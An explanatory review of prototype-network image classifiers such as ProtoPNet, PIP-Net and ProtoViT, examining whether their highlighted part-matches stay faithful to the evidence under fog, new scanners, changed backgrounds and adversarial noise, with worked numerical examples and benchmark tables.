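# Whether prototype networks' explanations stay faithful under distribution shift

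## How a prototype network classifies an image and explains it

A prototype network is an image classifier that scores each class by how closely parts of an image match learned examples, called prototypes. Given a photograph of a bird, it compares regions of the photograph with prototypes of heads, wings and feet, adds up the evidence for each species, and picks the species with the highest total. To explain the result, it shows the user each prototype as a patch cut from a training photograph, beside the new photograph with a box around the region that matched. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018), and most later designs modify it.

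These explanations appeal to people in medicine and other fields where someone has to decide whether to accept a classification. But the images a classifier is used on rarely come from quite the same source as its training images. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a photographer may work in different light. A prototype may then match the wrong part of the image, sometimes while the predicted class is still right, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the mismatch.

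### From pixels to a class score

ProtoPNet starts with a backbone, the neural network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. Chen and colleagues trained standard convolutional networks, which build up features by sliding small filters across the image, on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The backbone converts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, and corresponds by position to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. A prototype is a list of the same length, so prototypes and cells are points in the same space. Each species has ten prototypes, 2,000 in all.

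For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 feature vectors and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. The similarity score drops steeply as the distance grows. With ε set to 0.0001 for illustration, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7, and a squared distance of 10 scores 0.1. The score approaches zero at large distances but never becomes negative.

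The 49 similarities form the prototype's similarity map. The network keeps only the highest, which is the prototype's activation. Some location always has the highest value, however poor the match, so even in a photograph with no bird, all 2,000 prototypes have a best-matching location and a positive activation.

A final layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results for each class. A function called softmax then converts the totals into probabilities. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker activates a head prototype of that species at 6.499 and a wing prototype at 4.392. The network multiplies these and the activations of the species' other prototypes by their weights, adds them up to get the woodpecker total, and does the same for the other 199 species. Prototypes of closely related birds can still have clearly different activations.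 A picture of a clay-coloured sparrow activates a head prototype of that species at 3.954 and one of Brewer's sparrow at 1.447.

The software enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the image and overlays it as a heatmap. Each prototype is shown as a crop from its training image, the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of values in that image's enlarged map. A box on the new image marks the patch that the prototype activates most strongly. Because the 5% cut-off is relative to each map, the rule yields a rectangle whether the activation is 6 or 0.6. The rectangle is also reliable only if each cell of the map depends mainly on the pixels beneath it, which is not guaranteed in a deep backbone.

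### Training and projection

Training has three stages. In the first, an optimiser adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together to minimise a penalty for wrong classifications, a cluster cost and a separation cost. The cluster cost pulls at least one location in each training image towards a prototype of the image's own class. The separation cost pushes locations away from the prototypes of other classes. During this stage, the weights of the final layer stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class.

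The only labels used in this process are species names. No term in the objective rewards matching a head with a head, so any alignment between prototypes and body parts is a by-product of learning to tell species apart. Chen and colleagues report that prototypes generally do align this way, and that the training and test patches nearest to a prototype mostly show the same thing. The exceptions they describe are prototypes whose nearest patches come from several species. These usually correspond to background, and an automatic pruning step can remove them.

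The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch feature vector from a training image of the same class. Until then, a prototype is an arbitrary point that may not correspond to any picture. After projection, the software can display the matching patch.

Moving the prototypes could change the classifications. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly compared with their distance from the image's own features, the score of the correct class falls by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much movement the theorem allows. The score of a wrong class can rise by the same amount. With ten prototypes per class, this limit is never below 10 log 2, or about 6.9, so the theorem guarantees the classification only for images on which the leading class is ahead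 by roughly 14 points or more. It doesn't guarantee that the explanation stays the same, because it assumes that each prototype's best-matching location doesn't change.

In the last stage of training, the optimiser adjusts only the final-layer weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero. A class's score then depends mainly on what is present in the image, and much less on the image's lack of resemblance to other classes.

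On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet's accuracy came within 3.5 percentage points of the same backbones without prototypes, and it was higher with two of the six backbones. On full photographs, three of the networks reached 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, compared with 78.0%, 80.2% and 80.1% for the same backbones on cropped ones. This gap is consistent with backgrounds interfering with classification, though some of it may be due to the birds being smaller in the frame.

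### Later designs

In *Deformable ProtoPNet*, Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021) divided each prototype into four or nine parts whose relative positions change with the bird's pose. They also replaced distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. Accuracy on full bird photographs rose to 86.4%, but they acknowledged that some parts matched image regions that showed something else.

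*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, departs further by dropping the stored vector and with it the projection step. Each output channel of the backbone is itself a prototype. At every location, a softmax across the channels pushes the patch towards belonging to exactly one of them, and each channel's maximum over all locations is its presence score, between 0 and 1. The final layer has no negative weights and very few positive ones, so it works like a short scoring sheet. A typical image in the bird dataset involves about ten prototypes, of which about four count towards the predicted species.

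Other designs use vision transformers as backbones. A transformer cuts the image into patches and mixes information between all of them, so the vector for one patch can carry information from anywhere in the image. *ProtoPFormer* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2022) attached ordinary ProtoPNet prototypes to such backbones and found that many of the prototypes scored highest on the background. To correct this, it adds prototypes for the whole image and uses the transformer's attention values to screen out background patches before matching the remaining prototypes to parts. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) proposed ProtoViT, in which a prototype consists of several small pieces that must match neighbouring patches.

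Ma and colleagues regard it as decisive that ProtoViT keeps projection and ProtoPFormer does not. They argue that without projection, the training patch nearest to a prototype may still be arbitrarily far from it, so displaying that patch does not explain the network's reasoning. The objection seems weaker against PIP-Net. Its presence scores cannot exceed 1, so a training patch that scores close to 1 is nearly the best possible example of the prototype.

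### Three questions about one explanation

It is easy to ask whether an explanation is "right" without noticing that this can mean several things. A small example that Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, constructed helps to separate them. A network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation on the image |
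|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 |

Multiplying and adding gives 47 for the emperor penguin and 115 for the royal penguin, so the network outputs "royal penguin". Suppose the user sees only the strongest match, shown as a box at the bottom right of the photograph, next to a picture of a royal penguin's beak.

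The explanation is faithful if the score depends on the highlighted region. One can check this by altering the pixels outside the box. If the activation of 8 drops sharply even though the box is untouched, the evidence was outside the box.

A match is semantically correct if the boxed region shows what the prototype shows, such as a beak. Anyone who can recognise a beak can judge this from the photograph, without access to the network. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) formally require that two patches look similar to a ProtoPNet exactly when they look similar to a human. Their experiments found failures in both directions.

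The answers can differ. If the box lies on a patch of ice and the score of 8 does come from that ice, the match is semantically wrong but the explanation is faithful. It is also useful, because it shows that the network confuses ice with beaks. Xue and colleagues diagnosed the problem with transformers in much this way, from similarity maps that lit up on the background. The opposite case is more dangerous. If the box is around the beak but the score depends on the surrounding ice, the explanation looks right and hides the fault. If a prototype depicts ice and matches ice, the match is semantically correct and the explanation is faithful, but ice is still a poor reason to name a species.

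Two images can get the same explanation but different classes. Soria and colleagues consider a second image with activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal beak is still the strongest match, with the same score, so the user would see the same explanation. But the totals are now 137 for the emperor and 115 for the royal penguin, so the predicted class changes.

To find out how common this is, they trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets and counted how many of the strongest matches they had to fix to guarantee the predicted class, whatever the remaining scores were. The average for birds was 239, or 217 when the network was right and 352 when it was wrong. It was 78 for pets and 25 for car models, and fell below ten only for handwritten digits. Showing only the ten strongest matches therefore usually doesn't settle the class. These are worst-case counts, because the calculation lets each hidden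 score take any value from zero up to the lowest displayed one, including combinations that may never occur in a real photograph. Fewer matches might be enough in practice. Showing all 2,000 matches would settle the class by arithmetic, but few people would read them. PIP-Net's short scoring sheets come much closer to being both complete and readable.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is used on. Statisticians classify shifts by what happens to the images and their labels, and *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) describes the three basic types. In covariate shift, the images change, but the relation between an image and its correct label does not. In prior shift, some classes become more or less common. In concept shift, the relation between an image and its correct label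 changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes covariate shift in medicine to differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations.

For the study of prototypes it is more useful to sort shifts by what happens in the picture:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Image quality, while the content stays the same | Noise, blur, fog or compression at a set severity |
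| New device or site | Contrast, resolution and processing, often the patients too | A mammography classifier receives images from a different scanner model |
| New background | The surroundings of the object | A penguin photographed in a zoo instead of on ice |
| Changed shortcut | How often an incidental feature accompanies a label | A hospital's text marker no longer goes with the sicker patients |
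| Unknown class | The true class is missing from the training data | A photograph of a car reaches a bird classifier |

Outside the laboratory, different kinds of distribution shift can overlap. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) tests chest X-ray classifiers by moving them from one American collection, CheXpert, to another, MIMIC-CXR. The scanners, the patient population and the frequency of disease all change together, so if a prototype fails on the X-rays, it is hard to know which change caused the failure. The paper's mammography test varies only the scanner.

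Shortcuts are harder to place in the statistical scheme. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, distinguishes new domains from changed proportions of familiar groups, and shortcuts often fail because of the second kind of shift. The training data may include X-rays of both sick and healthy patients, each with and without the text marker, and only the proportions change later. Medical images contain many possible shortcuts. *SpurBreast* (2025), a breast MRI dataset built to study the problem, lists patient demographics, scanner artefacts and clinical setting as sources.

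Under any kind of shift, the prototypes stay fixed after training unless someone updates the network, but the feature vectors of new images change. This can change every distance d², and a location that would have ranked second in similarity to a prototype can rank first. If an image belongs to an unknown class, none of the known classes is correct, but softmax still divides all the probability among them. PIP-Net avoids this by leaving its scores unnormalised at inference, so they can all stay near zero.

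### The case for built-in explanations

Much of the interest in prototype networks rests on Rudin's (2018) argument against explaining opaque models after the fact, made in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Such an explanation is usually a second model that approximates the original. It must be wrong in some cases, because if it reproduced the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, the user cannot tell whether a given case is among the other 10%.

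Even an explainer that matches a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. An explainer that uses race could imitate it fairly well, since race correlates with both, but would wrongly indicate that the model uses race. Heatmaps of important pixels show where the evidence is but not what the model does with it. For one husky photograph that Rudin shows, the heatmaps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

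A prototype network needs no second model to explain it, because the comparisons it displays are terms in the sum that produces the class. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start, and one reason directly concerns distribution shift. A neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. Rudin contends that an interpretable model would have revealed this, and warns that accuracy can fall substantially when a hospital changes its equipment. But Rudin also says that an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed the problem, so the example supports examining explanations in general more than it supports building them into the model.

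*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of the field, gives three usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two hold for any image because they follow from the formula, but the third is an observation about particular images and could fail on others.

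In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) deliberately altered a ProtoViT so that it classified bird species with 85% accuracy while all its prototypes came from photographs of cars. Every displayed comparison still entered the sum, but none gave a meaningful reason for identifying a bird. Because the manipulation required full access to the model, the result shows what the architecture permits but not what usually happens. It still points to the backbone as the weak point, since Rudin's argument covers only the arithmetic that follows it. The backbone is itself the kind of opaque deep network that Rudin warns about, and a change in the images affects it before reaching any prototype.

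## Why a prototype can match the wrong place while the class stays right

A prototype network places each match at the image cell whose feature vector is nearest to that prototype, but it predicts the class from totals over many prototypes. A distribution shift moves the feature vectors, which can change the nearest cell without changing which class has the largest total. The network then predicts the right species, but one or more of its boxes lie on the wrong part of the image.

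### A worked example

In an invented example, a network distinguishes two bird species, A and B, with three prototypes each. Every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, so a species' total is the sum of its three activations. On a clear photograph of species A, the cell over the bird's head has a squared distance of 0.1 from A's head prototype, and a cell over the foliage behind the bird has a squared distance of 1.0. ProtoPNet's formula converts these distances into similarities of 2.40 and 0.69, so the prototype matches the head.

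Now suppose someone photographs the same bird in fog. The backbone learned its features from clear photographs, and the fog changes the feature vectors of the head and the foliage differently. The head cell is now at a distance of 0.5 from the prototype, and the foliage cell is at 0.3.

| | Clear photograph | Photograph in fog |
|---|---|---|
| A's head prototype, similarity at the head | 2.40 | 1.10 |
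| A's head prototype, similarity at the foliage | 0.69 | 1.47 |
| A's head prototype, activation (the higher of the two) | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| A's wing prototype, activation | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| A's tail prototype, activation | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Total for species A | 6.60 | 5.07 |
| Total for species B | 2.40 | 3.00 |

The head prototype now matches foliage, but species A still leads by about 2.1 points. Softmax gives it a probability of 89%, down from 98.5%. Even if the head prototype had contributed nothing, A would have scored 3.6 from the wing and tail, enough to beat B.

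The stray match helps the right class, because the foliage adds 0.37 more to A's total than the head would have. The similarity at the head fell by 54%, but the activation fell by only 39% because the network takes the maximum over all cells. Whenever a match moves to a different cell, that cell has a higher score than the original one, so the class total reflects only part of the drop at the original cell.

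A display that shows only the top match can also hide the mismatch. The head prototype had the strongest activation of the three on the clear photograph but has the weakest in fog, so the user sees a wing matched with a wing and has no reason to suspect a problem.

When a beak prototype matches ice, for example, the match is semantically wrong, but the explanation is still faithful if the score of 1.47 comes from the pixels in the box.

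### How far the feature vectors have to move

If a shift moves every feature vector by at most r, the triangle inequality implies that no distance between a cell and a prototype changes by more than r. Soria and colleagues also use this inequality to bound the similarities that an explanation leaves out. The match stays in the same cell if the second-nearest cell is more than 2r farther from the prototype than the nearest one. In the example, the unsquared distances on the clear photograph are 0.32 and 1.00, a gap of 0.68, so a shift that moves every vector by less than 0.34 cannot move the match.

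The class has a separate margin, which is how far its total score exceeds the runner-up's. The two margins can be very different on the same image. A bird with a distinctive wing and tail may have a large class margin even though its head and the foliage are almost equally close to the head prototype.

ProtoPNet's training acts directly on the lead by penalizing wrong classifications, but it does much less for the gap. Neither the cluster cost nor the separation cost pushes the foliage behind species A away from A's own prototypes. The separation cost has some indirect effect, because it pushes similar foliage behind other species away from those prototypes. But if a kind of background occurs mostly with one species, neither cost does much to keep it away from that species' prototypes.

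When a prototype's two strongest locations have nearly equal activation, even a mild change in the image can move the box. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), which tested several designs under low-level image changes, reports that the location of the maximum may vary while the broader pattern of activation stays relatively stable. A box can exaggerate such a change because it marks only the strongest location, whereas a heatmap would show both locations before and after. The paper also infers that the five strongest prototypes often have very similar activations. A small disturbance can then also change their order, and therefore which matches a user sees.

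Prototypes and classifications were not always equally robust in these tests. Pruning ProtoPNet made its prototypes slightly more stable on birds and cars but did not change the stability of its classifications. Of the designs tested, PIP-Net's matches were the most robust in both location and strength. *ProtoQuant* (2026) warns that a slight change to an image can alter the network's decision as well as the set of prototypes it activates.

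### Moving a match on purpose

The first demonstrations of the problem used noise designed to cause it. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, studied a predecessor of ProtoPNet that compares whole images of handwritten digits with 15 prototypes. For an ordinary image of a 2, the nearest prototype was another 2, at a distance of 0.23. After they added noise, the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, and both prototypes of a 2 were farther away, but the network still output "2". Zheng and colleagues traced the weakness to the network's first stage, where nothing limited how much a small change in the image could alter the distances to the prototypes. The weights that turn those distances into a class were constant.

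In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues extended the idea to ProtoPNet, where noise can also change the location of a match. They took a bird photograph that the network classified correctly and chose one of its most strongly activated prototypes. An optimiser then searched, in 40 small steps, for noise that lowered the prototype's similarity at the original location and raised it at another. The noise was confined to the patches relevant to the two locations and could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, about 3%, which is too little for people to see. In the example that gave the experiment its name, "Head on Stomach", a head prototype matched the bird's head in the clean photograph and its stomach in the noisy one, with an even higher score. The networks still correctly classified all the noisy images shown in the paper.

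In the fog example, the stray match was weak, and an attentive user might have noticed the low score. Hoffmann and colleagues produced stray matches that were remarkably strong for these networks, in which a score of 4 is already very high. A user therefore can't rely on a high score to show that the location is right.

To measure how often the method works, they drew 200 correctly classified test images for each network and tried to move the five strongest matches in each. The method succeeded on an image if at least one of the five moved to any other patch. They also tested a remedy, adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with added noise optimised to cause misclassification.

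| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Images with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

These rates are per image, so the success rate for a single prototype may be lower. The criterion also doesn't measure where the match went, so a move from the head to the neck counts as much as a move from the head to the stomach.

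Adversarial training helped even though it trains the network to keep its class under noise and does not directly constrain where prototypes match. It probably helped because a backbone trained this way changes its feature vectors less when the image changes slightly, which protects the match as well as the class. But accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points and roughly three images in ten remained vulnerable, a trade-off few users would accept in a bird classifier, let alone a medical one.

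### Why the worst case is not the usual case

The experiment shows that for nearly every image, some imperceptible change moves a match. The 99.5% figure does not estimate how often a match moves under a natural shift, because the optimiser had full access to the network and could search an enormous number of possible noise patterns for one that moved a particular match. The changes caused by fog or a new scanner are not selected this way. Much of their effect on the feature vectors may be unrelated to the gap between two particular cells, and some of it may even widen the gap.

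The 99.5% figure is also not an upper limit on what can go wrong in use, because the permitted noise was weak. Fog, heavy blur or different image processing can change many pixels by far more than 3%. A change that large, even if it was not chosen to move matches, may move some that the optimiser could not when restricted to 8 steps.

The class stayed right partly because the noise was aimed at the match. When Hoffmann and colleagues aimed noise of the same maximum strength at the class, the accuracy of both normally trained networks fell to zero, so the class prediction was not inherently more robust than the match. A natural shift has no target and can damage both.

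*ProtoTTA* (2026), which proposes a way of updating prototype networks while they are in use, reports that on corrupted images the prototypes of the correct class lost much of their activation and prototypes of wrong classes matched strongly. In the worked example, this would mean that A's total keeps falling and B's keeps rising until they cross. But the analysis was meant to explain a drop in accuracy, so it focuses mainly on images that the network misclassified. It doesn't report how many of the correctly classified images had a misplaced match. Finding that out requires naturally shifted images with part annotations, and a separate count for those that the network classifies correctly. Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment used a more ordinary disturbance, JPEG compression, but it measured how strong the matches were, not how many moved.

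### Spare prototypes

The predicted class can stay correct when one prototype matches the wrong place because the other prototypes contribute most of the total score, and many networks have more prototypes than they need. *ProtoPShare* (2020), which introduced a way of merging similar prototypes, found that randomly removing even half of the prototypes worked surprisingly well. With a ResNet-34 backbone, its merging method still worked reasonably well with 20% of the original prototypes.

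In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from networks trained on birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones for each dataset. Test accuracy held up if they recalculated the weights of the remaining prototypes, but if they only set the removed prototypes' weights to zero, accuracy declined as they removed more. In one network, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, even though the two were fairly different.

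The remaining prototypes contain enough information to replace the missing ones, but the original weights don't make full use of it. Under a distribution shift such as fog, nobody normally recalculates the weights, so a prototype that stops responding is more like one with a weight of zero. The experiments with recalculated weights therefore overstate the protection that redundancy gives under such a shift.

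In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) trained networks from the start with different numbers of prototypes. Each prototype is an output channel of the network, as in PIP-Net. Using one prototype per class instead of five lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 81.3% on birds and from 90.3% to 84.9% on cars. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, one prototype per breed was enough, with 93.1% accuracy compared with 92.8% for five. With ten prototypes per class, a few began to respond to uninformative regions, including background. Such prototypes can stay in a network because the others are enough to classify the image.

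### Prototype collapse

In the example with the head, wing and tail, the three prototypes were assumed to represent different parts of the bird. In practice, several prototypes of a class often represent the same feature, which researchers call prototype collapse. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) observed that ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per class were often redundant and did not always cover all the distinct parts. Several prototypes for snowmobiles showed background, and apart from one with snow in it, the set looked more like prototypes for aeroplanes.

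Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute prototype collapse to the way classifiers train. Late in training, the penalty for wrong classifications keeps pushing the network to represent images of the same class more alike, so their feature vectors draw together around a class mean μ, a process known as neural collapse. In the limit, the variation around μ disappears and every prototype of the class converges to μ, so ten prototypes contain no more information than one. Penalties that encourage prototypes to differ can slow this down, but Jia and colleagues argue that the classification penalty eventually outweighs them.

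If all the feature vectors of a class converged to μ, the bird's head and the foliage behind it would have identical feature vectors. Every cell would then be equally close to the prototype, and the location of the match would be arbitrary. Real networks stop well short of this, since their heatmaps are still localised. But to the extent that training moves them in this direction, it shrinks the difference in distance to the prototype between the matched cell and the others, which keeps the match in place, while the correct class's lead can keep growing.

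As a remedy, Jia and colleagues replace the penalties with a fixed rule that the prototypes of a class must have unit length and be at right angles to one another, so they cannot merge. Their method also switches off prototypes that a class doesn't need. It started with ten per class, and most bird images ended up using three. When they removed the right-angle rule, accuracy on birds fell from 88.4% to 85.2%, and a score for how reliably each prototype lands on the same body part fell from 76.8 to 65.0. This is good evidence that the rule helps, but weaker evidence for the theory behind it, since keeping prototypes apart could help regardless of what had brought them together.

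Carretero and colleagues measured collapse by location. For each test image, their score looks at the cells where the prototypes of the correct class have their maxima:

collapse = 1 − (number of different cells − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

The score is 0 if all the maxima are in different cells and 1 if they are all in the same one. With five prototypes sharing two cells, it is 0.75. In OPAL, as in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the prototypes compete for each cell. Carretero and colleagues compared this design with a variant that lacks the competition:

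| Dataset | Collapse without competition | Collapse with competition | Accuracy without competition | Accuracy with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77.3% | 1.7% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Cars | 78.7% | 1.4% | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 93.2% | 1.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Dogs | 93.6% | 4.9% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Flowers | 72.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 96.1% |

Without competition, the five prototypes for a dog breed peaked in about 1.3 different cells on average. OPAL's prototypes are orthogonal both with and without competition, so orthogonality alone does not make them match different places. Jia and colleagues' method addresses the same problem with a separate penalty for overlapping heatmaps.

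Collapse changes what happens when a shift disturbs one part of the image. Suppose that species A in the worked example had three copies of its head prototype instead of a head, a wing and a tail. Its total would be 7.2 on the clear photograph. In fog, all three copies would move to the foliage and the total would fall to 4.4. That would still beat species B's 3.0, so the class would be right even though every box was in the wrong place. The three matches would be one piece of evidence counted three times. If the shift hid the head without making the foliage more similar to it, all three activations would drop at once, with no wing or tail prototype to make up for them.

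### Accuracy as evidence about the prototypes

Carretero and colleagues' results show that high accuracy can be an unreliable sign of sensible prototypes, even without a distribution shift. On the two pet datasets, the collapsed variant was slightly more accurate than the full design, although the differences of 0.4 and 0.3 points are hardly larger than the variation between training runs. In a test on birds, they removed both the competition and the step that takes each prototype's maximum. Accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, while the score for landing on the same body part fell from 50.5 to 40.3.

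Baniecki and Biecek provide the most extreme case with their ProtoViT bird classifiers whose prototypes came from photographs of cars. They compared three backbones, and also tried prototypes from bird species that do not occur in the dataset:

| Backbone | Prototypes from the dataset's birds | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
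| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

Random guessing among 200 species would be 0.5% accurate. With the most accurate backbone, prototypes of cars worked as well as prototypes of unfamiliar birds, and were only 1.5 points less accurate than prototypes of birds in the dataset. When the network classified one least auklet, the main evidence was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

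A plausible explanation is that a classifier can work even if its reference points don't mean anything. If auklets' eyes are consistently more similar to a certain headlight than other birds' eyes are, that similarity helps identify auklets. Many varied similarities like this describe a feature vector in detail, and the final layer can learn which combinations go with which species. Baniecki and Biecek also found that several prototypes carried overlapping information and that their weights were partly interchangeable. They describe this as an exaggerated form of the redundancy already known from ordinary prototype networks.

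Baniecki and Biecek deliberately inserted the car prototypes, so their result doesn't estimate how often prototypes are meaningless. Ordinary projection would never have chosen them, so a simple safeguard would be to check that every prototype comes from a training image of the right class. Without this check, the substitution may be hard to notice, because a small patch of black bodywork can look like a black wing.

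The reply does less to defend accuracy as evidence that a network's prototypes are sensible. High accuracy supports that claim only if a network with senseless prototypes would probably have scored lower, regardless of how those prototypes got there. Accuracy is still some evidence for the smallest backbone, since car prototypes lowered its accuracy by 6.7 points. The other two lost at most 2.5 points, and a user would have to know quite precisely what accuracy to expect to notice a loss that small. A prototype that comes from the right species, and so passes the check on its origin, can also still match foliage in fog.

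## Whether the highlighted region is the evidence the network used

In the fog example, a box on the foliage meant the evidence came from the foliage. ProtoPNet does not guarantee that the box marks the source of the evidence, even on ordinary test images. The box comes from a 7 × 7 similarity map stretched to the size of the image, and each cell's feature vector can depend on pixels far outside that cell's square. A new background can therefore change a match that appears to lie entirely on the bird.

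### What a grid cell responds to

A convolutional layer computes each value from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, often 3 × 3. After two 3 × 3 layers, a value depends on 5 × 5 pixels, and layers that shrink the grid make this area grow faster. The part of the image that can influence a cell is called the cell's receptive field. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep the Faith* that the receptive field grows to cover the whole image in the standard backbones. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it to draw the boxes.

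Wolf and colleagues prove with a counterexample that stretching the map can highlight the wrong part of an image. Each of their network's two layers has a 3 × 3 filter with a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The input is a 3 × 3 image in which only the top-left pixel is bright. Each layer shifts the signal down and to the right, so the 2 × 2 output is active only in its bottom-right cell. The stretched map therefore highlights the bottom right of the image, which is blank.

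This shows that the procedure is invalid in general, but not how much it misleads in practice. Ordinary training does not push every filter in the same direction, and a cell may still respond mainly to the pixels beneath it.

Newer designs such as OPAL can have the same weakness. Carretero and colleagues call the patch at a prototype's maximum "the exact evidence" for the prototype's contribution. This is true of the feature vector at that location, since only that cell's value enters the score. But the vector comes from the last convolutional stage, so it can contain information from elsewhere in the image.

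### Altering only the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much a prototype's activation in trained networks depends on pixels outside the highlighted region. For each test photograph in the bird dataset, they took the prototype with the highest activation and drew the smallest rectangle around the top 10% of values in its enlarged similarity map. An optimiser then altered the pixels outside the rectangle, in 40 small steps, to lower the activation as much as possible. If the activation depended only on the pixels inside the rectangle, it would not change.

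They compared the prototype before and after the alteration in three ways. Let b and b′ be the two boxes, g and g′ the two activations, and r and r′ the number of prototypes from wrong classes that score higher than this one:

location change = 1 − (area shared by b and b′) / (area covered by b or b′)

activation change = (g − g′) / g

rank change = r′ − r

Each measure is an average over the test images. For example, if altering the ice around a penguin cut a beak prototype's activation from 8 to 2, the activation change for that image would be 75%.

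The benchmark covers four designs, all with a ResNet-34 backbone. ProtoPNet scores a match by the distance between the feature vector and the prototype, while TesNet projects the feature vector onto the prototype. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree.

| Design | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
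|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 places | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 places | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 places | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 places | 82.5% | 70.4% |

In ProtoPNet, optimised changes to the image outside the highlighted box reduced the strongest activation by nearly a quarter. Accuracy also fell by 8.2 percentage points, although the optimisation targeted a single prototype rather than the class.

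The average location change of 24% is harder to interpret. It could mean that every box slid sideways by about 14% of its width, which few users would notice, or that about three quarters of the boxes stayed in place and the rest moved to another part of the photograph.

A box can also change while the match stays the same. The box encloses all of the top 10% of values, so raising the similarity of a distant cell can stretch it even if the peak does not move. This may explain a result in *ProtoQuant*, whose method keeps the backbone frozen and compares cells with a learned codebook of vectors. With a transformer backbone, its activation change was only 0.07%, but its location change was 20.3%. *ProtoQuant* attributes the location change to imprecise visualisation. ProtoViT shows a similar pattern, with a location change of 21.7%, an activation change of 2.9% and a rank change of 1.3 places.

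Activation change is a poor basis for comparing designs because it depends on the formula that turns closeness into a score. Suppose the squared distance between a feature vector and a prototype, both of length 1, grows from 0.01 to 0.04. ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls 29%, from 4.6 to 3.3, while the cosine similarity of the same vectors falls 1.5%, from 0.995 to 0.98.

Sacha and colleagues credit TesNet's good results to its similarity function, because the model's scores hardly changed when they removed its special training penalties. But part of the advantage may arise because the function converts the same movement into a smaller percentage. TesNet's smaller rank change suggests a real difference as well. Its accuracy, however, fell by 5.8 points, more than ProtoPool's 4.8.

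The alterations are adversarial, so the figures don't estimate the effect of an ordinary change of background. They also don't isolate the background. When the box is on a bird's head, the pixels outside it include the bird's neck and wings, so a head prototype that responds partly to the neck is counted as misaligned, just like one that responds to leaves. These are very different faults when the concern is a new background. The bird dataset includes outlines of the birds, so the test could be modified to alter only background pixels.

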